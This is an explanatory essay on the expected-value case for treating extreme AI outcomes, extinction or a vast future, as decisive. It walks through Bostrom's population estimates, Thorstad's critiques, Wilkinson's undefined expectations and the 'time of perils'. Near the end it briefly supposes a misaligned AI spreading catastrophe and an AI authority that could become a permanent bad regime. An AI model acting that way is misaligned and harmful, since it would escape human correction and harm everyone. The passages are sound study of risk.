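# Extreme outcomes in the moral evaluation of transformative AI

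## What it means for extreme outcomes to decide an evaluation

To evaluate artificial intelligence morally is to judge how much good and harm it will do, and which choices about it would leave the world better off. Many of the effects people expect from AI are familiar, such as better tools, lost jobs in some trades and somewhat faster growth. Some researchers also take seriously the possibility that advanced AI might destroy human civilisation, or that it might help to bring about a future much longer and better than anything in history. Both outcomes may be improbable, but a standard way to compare choices under uncertainty is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability. On this method, an outcome with a 1% chance can outweigh everything that will probably happen, if it is good or bad enough. Philosophers disagree about whether to accept this result, partly over facts,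 partly over value and partly over what makes a choice rational.

### The terms of the calculation

An outcome is a complete way things could turn out, including everything that matters morally. People who make choices about AI seldom settle which outcome occurs, but they make some outcomes more likely and others less likely. Probability here usually means a degree of confidence, because there is no record of past AI transitions from which to calculate frequencies. Value is a number for how good an outcome is, counting everyone's interests and not only the decision-maker's.

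The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃ + …

The introductory essay *Tiny probabilities of great value* compares two charities. One saves a single life for certain. The other has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people, so its expected value is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 lives, ten times as much. The word "expected" is slightly misleading, because a donor to the riskier charity should expect to save nobody, which happens 99 times in 100. The first charity is a safe bet, and the second is a long shot, meaning a gamble that very probably achieves nothing but may do enormous good.

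For the sum to mean anything, the numbers must reflect how far apart the outcomes are, not just their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker who faces a 60% chance of rain. If getting wet scores 0, staying dry but carrying an umbrella scores 5, and staying dry without one scores 10, then taking the umbrella has an expected value of 5 and leaving it has 4. If the scores are instead 2, 4 and 8, the order is the same, but taking the umbrella now has an expected value of 4 and leaving it has 4.4. Likewise, someone who says only that a flourishing future would be better than an ordinary one has not said how much better, which the calculation requires.

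### Ordinary and extreme outcomes of AI

Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The term comes from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. The fuller description in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016) covers AI that could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology of that importance, AI that could do the jobs that made up most full-time employment in 2016 at roughly the cost of human workers, and surveillance systems or weapons powerful enough to cause a change that large on their own.

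Calling AI "transformative" sets a high bar. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human wellbeing and empowerment across recorded history and found that the change following the industrial revolution was far larger than those around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and the two world wars. Muehlhauser adds that people who talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually mean something much smaller. That smaller change is a mundane outcome, in which AI alters life within the range of past technologies. An extreme outcome, or tail outcome, is far better or far worse than the typical ones and lies at the edge of the probability distribution. "Transformative" describes only the size of a change, which could be for better or worse.

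An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been worth. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) use an example to show why the definition covers more than extinction. A totalitarian regime takes over the whole planet, uses mass surveillance to prevent any revolt, and rules for thousands of years until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. Most of the loss occurs when the regime becomes impossible to remove, long before the extinction. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. They call an event that makes the expected value of the future much greater than before an existential eucatastrophe, and the origin of life was probably one.

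What counts as a "large" fraction is not precisely defined. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, suggests that 90% would do and that 50% would also be reasonable. Greaves also notes that the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* need not be a catastrophe if successors with the same capacity for intelligence and wellbeing took our place. So to assign a value to extinction, one has to decide what exactly would be lost.

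The value assigned to an extreme outcome such as extinction depends largely on how we count people who would never be born. On the total view, the value of a population is the sum of the wellbeing in it, so more happy lives are better, and extinction loses the value of all the good lives that would have followed. On a person-affecting view, a choice matters only for its effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. Extinction is then terrible for the people it kills, but the absence of later generations is not a further loss to anyone. Two people who agree on every forecast about AI can therefore assign very different values to extinction.

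### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI has three possible outcomes. A mundane outcome has a 98% probability and a value of 1, a catastrophe has a 1% probability and a value of −100, and a utopia has a 1% probability and a value of 10,000. A value of zero represents a world in which AI made no difference.

The expected value is 0.98 − 1 + 100 = 99.98, while the median outcome is worth 1. A mundane future has a 98% chance of occurring but contributes only 0.98 to the expected value.

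Moving 0.1 percentage points of probability from the mundane outcome to utopia, a change hardly anyone would notice in a forecast, adds 0.001 × 9,999, or about 10, to the expected value. To gain as much without changing the probabilities, one would have to make the mundane outcome about eleven times as good, since 0.98 × 10 = 9.8.

In this example, the value of preventing the catastrophe depends mostly on what replaces it. If its 1% probability goes to the mundane outcome, the expected value rises by 0.01 × 101 = 1.01, about as much as it would from doubling the value of ordinary AI. If the same 1% goes to utopia, the gain is 101, a hundred times as large. Arguments for giving extinction risk overwhelming priority usually depend on the assumption that a world that survives has a fair chance of going on to something very good.

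### Shares of value and differences between options

Whether utopia supplies all of the expected value in the example depends on where zero is set. Zero could equally be the value of the catastrophe, which would make every other outcome a gain, or the value of utopia, which would make every other outcome a shortfall. The outcomes and the differences in value between them would stay the same.

| Contribution to expected value | Zero = AI makes no difference | Zero = catastrophe | Zero = utopia |
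|---|---|---|---|
| Mundane outcome (98%) | 0.98 | 98.98 | −9,799.02 |
| Catastrophe (1%) | −1 | 0 | −101 |
| Utopia (1%) | 100 | 101 | 0 |
| Total | 99.98 | 199.98 | −9,900.02 |
| Gain from moving 0.1 points from mundane to utopia | 9.999 | 9.999 | 9.999 |

With zero at the catastrophe, utopia and the mundane outcome contribute about half each. With zero at utopia, utopia contributes nothing at all. Only the bottom row stays put. The general rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, is that adding a constant to every value, or multiplying every value by the same positive number, never changes which option comes out ahead. (Greaves avoids the problem by defining the value of humanity's future as a difference in the first place, namely the amount that immediate, painless extinction would remove.)

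So a claim that extreme outcomes dominate should be a claim about a comparison. Extreme outcomes decide a comparison when they supply most of the difference in expected value between two options. Some care is needed even here, because splitting the difference outcome by outcome would let the choice of zero back in. The remedy is to measure each extreme outcome from the mundane one. The difference that a new option makes is then the sum of these parts:

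- the change in the probability of utopia × (value of utopia − value of the mundane outcome)
- the change in the probability of catastrophe × (value of catastrophe − value of the mundane outcome)
- the probability of the mundane outcome under the new option × any improvement in that outcome

Every part is a probability multiplied by a gap, and gaps do not depend on zero.

The test can give a different answer from the one the totals suggest. For example, a programme that brings AI into hospitals might double the value of the mundane outcome without changing any probabilities. Expected value, on the original scale, would rise from 99.98 to 100.96. Because utopia contributes 100 to both totals, it doesn't affect the 0.98 increase, and anyone deciding whether to fund the programme can ignore utopia.

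That holds only if the programme leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose it also lowers the chance of utopia by one in 10,000, perhaps by drawing talented people away from other work. The loss is 0.0001 × 9,999, or about 1, which cancels the benefit to patients. The evaluation depends on the probability shift, the amount by which a choice changes the probability of an outcome, rather than on the probability itself. A utopia with a 1% chance can overturn a choice that changes that chance very slightly, but is irrelevant if the choice cannot change it. No one could measure an effect of one in 10,000 on the long-run future, which is one reason people who agree about the method still disagree about what to do.

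### Expected value and expected utility

The discussion so far has assumed that an outcome 10,000 times as good counts 10,000 times as much. Expected utility theory, the orthodox account of rational choice, does not require this. It requires only that a person's choices maximise the expectation of *some* utility function, a scale that represents their preferences. Utility need not increase in proportion to value, so the theory allows for risk aversion.

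In the earlier choice between saving one life for certain and a 1% chance of saving 1,000, a donor who maximises expected value prefers the gamble, because it saves ten lives in expectation. Another donor agrees that 1,000 lives are 1,000 times as valuable as one but ranks gambles by the expected square root of the number saved. This donor prefers the certain rescue, which scores 1, while the gamble scores 0.01 × 31.6, or about 0.32. Both donors are consistent and satisfy expected utility theory.

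The difference between the two ideas can change the result of the AI example. If someone's utility for utopia is 50 instead of 10,000 and the other numbers stay the same, moving 0.1 percentage points of probability from the mundane outcome to utopia adds 0.049 to expected utility, exactly as much as making the mundane outcome 5% better. So someone can hold that rationality means maximising expected utility without agreeing that extreme outcomes should decide an evaluation. That also requires the premise that the scale used for decisions should be proportional to value itself.

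### From Pascal to Bostrom

The idea that an extreme outcome can decide an evaluation began with gambling. In the seventeenth century Blaise Pascal argued that a person unsure whether God exists should bet on God, because the prize is infinite and the stake finite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* reports Ian Hacking's judgement that this was "the first well-understood contribution to decision theory". In ordinary gambling, Pascal's rule sets the fair stake at the probability of winning times the prize. In 1713 Nicolaus Bernoulli raised a problem for this rule, the one behind the St Petersburg game, in which the expected winnings are infinite although the player will almost certainly win very little. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, Gabriel Cramer replied in 1728 that sensible people value money by the use they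 can make of it, and Daniel Bernoulli, working independently, proposed in 1738 that the usefulness of wealth grows only with its logarithm. Each extra million then adds less, so huge, improbable prizes no longer dominate the calculation. It is far from obvious that the same reply works for lives, since the billionth person's happiness is worth no less to that person than the first one's was. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, applied expected value to future lives and concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than developing technology quickly. If civilisation could spread through space and support vast numbers of worthwhile lives, every year of delay would lose an enormous amount of value. But galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause or prevent lasts years or decades. One per cent of a billion years is 10 million years,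 so Bostrom reckoned that reducing existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. This was advice for people who hold the total view. On a person-affecting view, Bostrom thought, safety has to compete with speed, because people alive now may die before the benefits arrive.

### Where the dispute lies

The result in the worked example depends almost entirely on the size of the stakes. If the value of utopia is lowered from 10,000 to 100, the same probability shift is worth about as much as a 10% improvement in ordinary AI. Such a revision could come from physics, from doubts about how good a very large future would be, or from a different view of whether future lives count.

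The probability of the extreme outcomes is a separate question, and nobody can settle it by counting cases. It is harder still to know how much anyone can change that probability. A tenth of a percentage point is a large change for one person, company or law to make. If the change is one in a billion, the utopia in the example adds only 0.00001, and the utopia would have to be far larger to make up for so small a change.

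People can also disagree about which decision rule to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four major challenges even to the more permissive expected utility theory: infinite or unbounded value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. At least three of them bear directly on choices about transformative AI. Better forecasts would not remove this disagreement, because someone who rejects expected value as a guide can accept every number in the calculation and still prefer the sure improvement.

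## How very large futures come to outweigh everything else

The earlier example used a made-up value of 10,000 for utopia. Attempts at a real estimate usually start with a count of the people who might one day live. The resulting numbers are so large that even a tiny probability of securing such a future seems to outweigh any ordinary good.

### Counting the lives

Suppose Earth supports ten billion lives a century and stays habitable for another billion years, or ten million centuries. Then 10¹⁰ × 10⁷ = 10¹⁷ people have yet to be born, about a million times the roughly 10¹¹ who have lived so far.

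The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people, Parfit thought, see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war. With a population of eight billion, that war kills about 7.9 billion people, and the remaining 80 million deaths seem a small addition. But those 80 million would have been the ancestors of everyone who came later. If 10¹⁷ people would have come later, the difference in lives lost between the two wars is over ten million times the difference between peace and the 99% war.

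In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom quotes Parfit's comparison and estimates the loss. The most conservative estimate assumes a billion people on Earth for a billion years, each living about a century, which makes 10¹⁶ lives. If people settle the accessible universe, Bostrom's lower bound is 10³⁴ years of biological human life. If most future minds run on computers instead, the lower bound is 10⁵⁴ years of experience, or 10⁵² lives of ordinary length.

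*Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom's 2003 paper, shows how numbers of this size are calculated. Bostrom assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about 10¹³ stars. Computers built around a star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain performs roughly 10¹⁷ or fewer. That allows 10²⁵ minds per star and 10³⁸ in the supercluster, or about 10³⁸ lives a century. If there were only biological humans, with ten billion per star, the figure would be 10²³.

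Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, compares Bostrom's conservative estimate with others by the philosophers William MacAskill and Hilary Greaves. Each estimate is the number of people a region could support multiplied by how long it could support them. The last column below gives the expected number of lives gained by a choice that raises the probability of the whole future by one part in 100 million.

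| Future | Lives per century | Centuries | Total lives | Expected gain from a shift of 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth (Bostrom) | 10⁹ | 10⁷ | 10¹⁶ | 10⁸ |
| Earth (MacAskill) | 10¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁶ | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 5 × 10⁸ |
| Solar system (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10¹⁹ | 10⁸ | 10²⁷ | 10¹⁹ |
| Milky Way (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10²⁵ | 10¹¹ | 10³⁶ | 10²⁸ |
| Accessible universe, digital minds (Bostrom) | | | 10⁵² | 10⁴⁴ |

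The top row contains Bostrom's best-known claim, that lowering existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. The arithmetic is correct, since a millionth of a percentage point is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸, and 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸. Thorstad cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. At that rate, a project that lowered existential risk by this amount would be worth as much as $500 billion spent on bed nets.

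Bostrom then gives the figure of 10⁵² lives only a 1% chance of being right, and considers reducing the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. He says this is worth a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰. The correct result is 10³⁰, because a 1% chance of 10⁵² lives is worth 10⁵⁰ lives, and the reduction in risk is 10⁻²⁰. Bostrom understated the result by a factor of ten billion, but the error doesn't change the argument.

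The multiplication relies on the total view, and Bostrom also assumes that lives are usually good and count the same whenever they occur. The result can remain large even if these assumptions hold only in part. If only a hundredth of what matters adds up across people, 10¹⁶ becomes 10¹⁴, and the shift of 10⁻⁸ is still worth a million lives. The multiplication also depends on the assumptions that people either secure all of the future's value or lose all of it, and that humanity will last the full billion years if it survives the present danger.

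### Why uncertainty raises the average

Nobody knows the right exponent, and in an expected-value calculation this uncertainty usually strengthens the case.

Suppose the best guess is that the future contains 10¹⁶ lives, but the true number is equally likely to be ten times smaller or ten times larger. The average of 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ is 5.05 × 10¹⁶, about five times the original guess. The two possible errors don't cancel because the guess is either too high by 9 × 10¹⁵ lives or too low by 9 × 10¹⁶.

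A smoother version uses a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve drawn over the exponent instead of the number itself. Its median is the middle estimate, with half the probability on each side. The ratio of the mean to the median is

mean ÷ median = exp(σ²/2)

where σ is 2.303 times the standard deviation in orders of magnitude. With a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the mean is about 14 times the median. With two, it is about 40,000 times the median, and with three, about 23 billion times. A person whose middle estimate is 10¹⁶ lives, give or take two orders of magnitude, should therefore use roughly 4 × 10²⁰ as the expected number.

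The future will probably be much smaller than that mean. With a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, the chance that it is at least as large as the mean is only about 1.1%, yet those outcomes supply about 99% of the mean. The mean therefore depends almost entirely on a small probability, even before considering how likely extinction is or what can be done about it.

The result is also very sensitive to the top of the distribution, where there is the least evidence. If futures with more than 10¹⁷ lives turned out to be impossible, and all the probability above that point moved down to it, the mean would be about four times the median instead of 40,000 times. Two people can therefore agree on the median and nearly everything below it, yet disagree by a factor of 10,000 about the expected size of the future.

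### When the expected value has no answer

Physics may not limit how valuable the future can be, or we may not be certain that it does. Wilkinson (2022) argues in *The unexpected value of the future* that the future may then have no expected value, not even an infinite one.

The problem is easiest to see in a gamble known as the Pasadena game. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that happens on toss number n, the payoff is 2ⁿ/n, which is a gain if n is odd and a loss if n is even. The probability of stopping at toss n is 1/2ⁿ, so the expected value ought to be

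1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

The sum of the terms approaches 0.69 in this order. It approaches 0.35 if two losses follow each gain, and other orders can produce any total. Expected value theory does not specify an order for adding the outcomes, so the game has no expected value, even though every possible payoff is finite.

Wilkinson argues that the real future may behave like this. In his scenario, humanity survives to some distant time about which we can infer nothing specific from present evidence. By then people live in many clusters, so far apart that a disaster in one cannot reach the others. In any period each cluster may die out, but it is at least as likely to found a new one. The total value of the future is proportional to the combined number of years that all the clusters last. It may be positive or negative, because people's lives may be happy or miserable.

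Under these assumptions, the probability density for a total value v falls in proportion to 1/|v|^1.5 when |v| is large. The chance of a future at least 100 times as large is then only ten times smaller. Each hundredfold increase in size therefore contributes about ten times as much to the expected value as the one before it, so the sum over good futures grows without limit. The sum over bad futures is likewise negative infinity, so the total expected value is undefined. Assuming that happy futures are more likely than miserable ones does not help, since both sums still diverge.

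Wilkinson grants that growth may not be able to continue forever, or that some physical event could destroy every cluster at once. But if the model has any probability above zero of being right, the overall calculation has the same defect. Someone who ranks options by expected value then could not say that saving a child is better than doing nothing, or even that two breakfast cereals with identical effects on the future are equally good. Being certain that growth has a limit would avoid the problem. That requires great confidence about physics and cosmology over unlimited time, though it may be no stranger than letting such a model determine what to do today.

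Wilkinson considers two solutions. The first uses a utility scale on which very large gains and losses count for progressively less, which makes the sums finite but gives up risk neutrality. The second keeps risk neutrality and changes how options are compared. It matches the outcomes of two options by percentile and subtracts one from the other at each point. It then adds up the differences, leaving out an equal small probability at the top and bottom, and takes the limit of the total as the excluded probability shrinks to zero. If two options are the same except that a child lives in one of them, the difference at every percentile is one life, so this method ranks saving the child as better.

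The repair does not reduce the influence of large stakes. If good futures are more likely than bad ones in Wilkinson's model, the total in favour of a lower extinction risk grows without limit as the slivers shrink, and any reduction in that risk outweighs any finite benefit to people alive now. Wilkinson concludes that the repair supports an even stronger form of longtermism, the view that in many important decisions the best options are those that most improve the far future.

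### What survival is worth if danger continues

Thorstad, a philosopher who has written several critiques of these calculations, accepts the total view and expected value for the sake of argument. The disagreement is about what follows from surviving. *High risk, low reward* starts from a simple model, due to Ord, in which every century of human existence has the same value v and carries the same risk r of extinction. The value of the future is then the value of each century multiplied by the chance of surviving to the end of it:

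v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If the risk is 20% a century, the whole future is worth only four centuries of human life, compared with 999 centuries if the risk is 0.1%.

Now suppose that someone can cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, without changing the risk in any later century. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Surviving it secures this century's value, v, and after it the same future as before, worth v(1 − r)/r. Together these come to v/r. So the gain is

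fr × v/r = fv

Halving this century's risk is worth the same whether the risk is high or low, because a higher risk leaves more danger to remove but a shorter expected future to protect. Halving it from 20% to 10% raises the chance of survival by 0.1, and survival is worth 5v, so the gain is 0.5v. Halving it from 2% to 1% raises the chance by only 0.01, but survival is worth 50v, so the gain is again 0.5v. Even an action that removed all of this century's risk would be worth only v, the value of one century of human life.

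Reducing the risk by a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is higher. Lowering it by 0.1 points is worth 0.5v if the risk is 0.2% a century, but 0.005v if it is 20%. People who want others to take extinction seriously usually argue that the risk is high. Ord, for instance, puts the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. In this model, that argument weakens their case unless they add that the danger will pass.

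In Bostrom's conservative case, surviving this century is worth 10¹⁶ lives. If we instead assume a billion lives a century and a constant risk of 20% per century, it is worth 5 × 10⁹. Raising the chance of survival by 10⁻⁸ is then worth 50 lives instead of 100 million, and $250,000 of bed nets could save as many.

A natural reply is that later centuries may be better or more populous than this one. Thorstad calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by 10% if a century's value grows in proportion to its number, the square of that number or its cube. Cubic growth roughly fits a civilisation that spreads through space in all directions at a steady speed.

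| Value of later centuries | Risk 20% a century | Risk 2% | Risk 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear growth | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| Quadratic growth | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
| Cubic growth | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v |

The values in the bottom right of the table are astronomical, but those in the left-hand column are not, even if the spread through space begins at once. Supposing that people today can make every future century safer doesn't raise the value much either. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth in every century would add five-ninths of v, and cutting it by nine-tenths would add 45v.

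In *Three mistakes*, Thorstad also objects to describing the change as "a millionth of one percentage point". Bostrom's multiplication requires a change in the chance of lasting the whole billion years. If the risk is constant and anywhere near present estimates, that chance is practically zero. To raise it to even one in 100 million, people would have to hold the risk below about 1.8 in a million (Thorstad gives 1.6) in each of ten million centuries, which is about 100,000 times lower than 20%. Thorstad allows that Bostrom's claim is not strictly false, but a change that sounds tiny may require an unprecedented achievement that depends mostly on later generations.

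The same correction affects estimates that policymakers might use. In a widely cited 2017 analysis, Millett and Snyder-Beattie considered spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%, with 10¹⁶ years of human life at stake. On their highest estimate of the danger, this would cost 12.5 cents per year of life saved. When Thorstad adds a 20% risk of extinction each century from all causes, the cost rises to $50. If the money reduces biological risk only in the present century, the cost becomes $250, compared with roughly $100 for the best global health programmes. The spending might still be worthwhile, but it is no longer hundreds of times more cost-effective than those programmes.

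### Smaller populations and fading effects

Low fertility could also keep the future population small, even without extinction. The first table estimates how many people a region could hold, but Thorstad points out that demographers ask how many it is likely to hold. Fertility has fallen from over five children per woman in 1965 to about 2.3, and in many countries it is well below the roughly two needed to keep a population stable. In most projections, the world's population peaks by 2100 at no more than 11 or 12 billion and then declines. Geruso and Spears, whose work Thorstad reports, extended the trend on the assumption that fertility settles at 1.66. They found that only 20 to 30 billion more people would be born, even with no extinction risk. A shift of 10⁻⁸ would then be worth at most 300 lives.

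Such a projection over many centuries also deserves some suspicion. Groups with high birth rates might come to make up most of the population, or technology might make raising children much easier. Thorstad replies that fertility is falling quickly even in the highest-fertility groups, that children only partly inherit their parents' preferences about family size, and that washing machines and shorter working hours have not reversed the decline so far. These are reasons to take a small future seriously, but not to be sure of one. A 1% chance of 10¹⁶ lives still adds 10¹⁴ lives to the expected total.

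The argument applies much less to digital minds. Copying a program does not require anyone to want a family, and Thorstad notes that digital populations programmed to value expansion might be far more likely than humans to fill the available space. Anyone persuaded by the demographic evidence should therefore conclude that AI makes nearly all of the very large futures possible. Whether digital minds would have lives worth counting is then one of the largest uncertainties in estimating the value of these futures.

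Assumptions about space settlement matter even in an optimistic model. The philosopher Christian Tarsney compared a million dollars spent on health, which yields 10,000 years of healthy life, with the same sum spent on lowering extinction risk. His model assumes that humanity starts to settle the stars within a thousand years and expands at a tenth of the speed of light. Thorstad reports that the spending on extinction risk does more good in this model if the later risk of extinction is below about 1.34% a century. Thorstad then assumes that each colony needs a thousand years to grow before it sends out settlers, which slows the expansion twentyfold and lowers the threshold to 0.145% a century. With that change, the health spending is 500 times better if the later risk is 1.34% a century.

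Another doubt is about how long the effects of a choice last. The online post *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* observes that where researchers can accurately measure an intervention's effects, as in global health, those effects shrink to nothing over years or decades. It predicts the same for efforts to prevent extinction. If, for example, a tenth of the remaining effect disappeared each century, the total would equal ten centuries of the initial effect, however long humanity lasted. With ten billion lives a century, reducing the probability of extinction by 10⁻⁸ would then amount to 1,000 lives.

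However, the comparison with health programmes is weaker than it looks. The effect of a bed net fades partly because places without nets catch up, but an extinct species does not catch up, so the difference between survival and extinction lasts for as long as the species would have survived. The effect on the probability of survival can still fade if another catastrophe would have followed soon afterwards anyway. In that case, the doubt about fading largely repeats Thorstad's point about continuing risk, and the two should not count as independent reasons to lower the estimated stakes.

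### The time of perils

People who think both the danger is high and the stakes are astronomical generally believe that the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils", in which a civilisation has acquired the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power. If it survives this period, it may be safe for a very long time.

Thorstad adds this to the simple model. The risk is r for N centuries and then drops to a much lower level s. The value of the safe future that follows is v(1 − s)/s. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

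fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s

The term before the plus sign is the benefit during the dangerous period, and it is never more than v. An astronomical value can come only from the other term, the increase in the chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of safety. If the present risk is 20% a century, cutting this century's risk by 10% has the following values.

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 | 50 |
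|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

A very large future can outweigh everything else only if the danger ends soon and the later risk is very low. *High risk, low reward* gives the analogy of a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If this lasts for a weekend, the person has a 64% chance of surviving to enjoy a long life and should spend heavily on safety. If it lasts a year, the chance of survival is about 4 in 10³⁶, and it makes more sense to enjoy the time left.

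One suggestion is that the risk would fall by a factor of hundreds or thousands because humanity will grow wiser and more united. Thorstad answers that some countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so a world government would have at most twenty times as many people to protect as they do. Another suggestion is that space settlement would reduce the risk by protecting people against asteroids and supervolcanoes. But Ord puts natural risk at about one in 10,000 this century, a small part of his one-in-six estimate of total risk, and a misaligned AI or an engineered disease might well reach Mars too.

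Leopold Aschenbrenner argues on economic grounds that existential risk should rise for a time and then fall towards zero. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they should spend a growing share of their resources on safety. Thorstad thinks this is among the best arguments available, but objects that new technology, rather than consumption, causes most of the risk, and that safety research can create dangers of its own. A method for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also steer them towards it. The model also assumes that societies divide their resources in the best way, which they have not done so far. A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, an online version of Thorstad's argument, suspects that the model's result depends mostly on the assumption that safety research reduces risk exponentially and fast.

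The most important reply here is that aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably pursues the goals people intend, might bring civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other existential risk. Thorstad mentions this argument but sets it aside because it raises too many questions about AI to settle in the same paper. It has one clear advantage over the other replies: AI could bring a large drop in risk within a century or two. If the dangerous period lasts only the present century and the later risk is 0.1%, a 10% cut in today's risk is worth 20v.

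But for people to have a good chance of lasting the full billion years, the AI would have to keep the risk at around one in ten million a century or less. An authority strong enough to guarantee that would also be very hard to remove if its aims were bad, and a permanent bad regime is itself an existential catastrophe. The argument does explain why AI can look so important to those who accept it. They see AI as both a large part of the present danger and the most likely way for that danger to end, so they think nearly the whole future depends on the transition to advanced AI.

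Rejecting all of these stories also requires a strong assumption. Even a low risk rules out a long future almost completely if it never falls. *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?* comments on a model in which the yearly risk settles at one in 10,000, and calculates that the chance of lasting another million years is then about 10⁻⁴³. The commenter thinks this amounts to assuming that a long-lived advanced civilisation is impossible. Someone might reasonably believe that such a civilisation is unlikely, but a probability this small is much harder to justify.

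### A small credence in a very large future

Tarsney replies to objections like Thorstad's that, in expected-value reasoning, even a small credence in the time of perils, or in a settled universe full of digital minds, is enough for very large futures to outweigh everything else.

Suppose someone is 99.9% confident in Thorstad's model, in which a 20% risk recurs every century and surviving this century is worth 5v. They give the remaining 0.1% to the possibility that humanity will be safe after this century for the ten million centuries that Earth stays habitable. The expected value of surviving this century is then 0.999 × 5v + 0.001 × 10,000,000v, or about 10,005v. A 10% cut in this century's risk, which raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, is worth about 200v, compared with 0.1v under Thorstad's model alone. Thorstad's model contributes almost nothing to the 200v, despite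 its 99.9% probability.

The credence can be far smaller with Bostrom's largest figure, 10⁵² lives. If the chance that survivors go on to such a future is only one in a billion billion, or 10⁻¹⁸, the expected value of surviving is still 10³⁴ lives, more than any estimate for a humanity that stays on Earth. It would fall to the 5 × 10¹⁰ lives that Thorstad's model gives for ten billion people a century only if the credence were about 5 in 10⁴². Hardly any argument about fertility, colonisation or the future of AI could justify so much confidence that this future will not happen.

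Within expected value theory this reply is very hard to reject, but its estimate of the stakes already relies on the controversial part of the theory, the weight it gives to tiny probabilities. The figure of 10³⁴ is itself an enormous number of lives multiplied by a minute probability. A donor who lowers extinction risk by 10⁻⁸ has a 10⁻²⁶ chance of making the difference between extinction and the vast future, and that chance counts as 10²⁶ lives in the calculation. Someone who doubts that such small probabilities deserve so much weight has the same reason to doubt the figure of 10³⁴.

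The milder version relies less on very small probabilities. It needs only a 0.1% credence that Earth will be safe for a billion years, and most people would take a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster seriously. At ten billion lives a century, that credence makes the expected stakes about 10¹⁴ lives. The donor's shift of 10⁻⁸ is then worth a million lives, and it is the only very small probability left in the calculation.

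## How value is spread between extinction and the best possible future

A civilisation could last a billion years and achieve only a small part of what was possible, or contain so much misery that it would have been better if it had not survived. The calculations so far have mostly left out these possibilities, because they assume that humanity either gets the full value of a very large future or gets none of it. Which extreme outcome determines the result of an evaluation of AI therefore depends on how good the futures in between are and how bad the worst ones could be.

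### The "OK outcome" rule

Bostrom proposed "maxipok" as a rule of thumb for people who want to do as much good as they can, whoever benefits. Someone who follows it tries to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe, and ignores differences among OK outcomes.

Putting the prevention of catastrophe ahead of improving good futures makes sense if good futures differ little in value. Suppose every possible future is worth either less than 1% of the best one or more than 95% of it. Improving an already good future then gains less than 5% of the maximum, while turning a catastrophe into a good future gains more than 94%. *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines this two-cluster picture. It quotes Bostrom's remark that the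 idea of existential risk is most useful if likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful if their value varies continuously.

Redefining catastrophe does not remove the difficulty. If a catastrophe is a loss of at least 90% of the potential value, which Greaves thought a reasonable threshold, a future worth 15% of the best counts as OK, and the rule gives no reason to prefer a future worth 100%. If the threshold is 50%, OK futures differ in value by at most a factor of two, but many pleasant futures count as catastrophes.

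### Why a good future may be far from the best

In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that most futures in which humanity survives will fall well short of what was possible. They set the value of extinction at zero and define a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A near-best future, or eutopia, has at least 90% of that value, and a mostly-great future has at least 50%.

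They measure these percentages with gambles. A future is worth less than half as much as the best one if a coin toss between the best future and extinction would be better than having that future for certain. This builds an attitude to risk into the scale. Someone might refuse the coin toss only out of caution, but on this definition the refusal means that the sure future is at least half as good as the best. Some disagreement about how value is spread may therefore be disagreement about risk.

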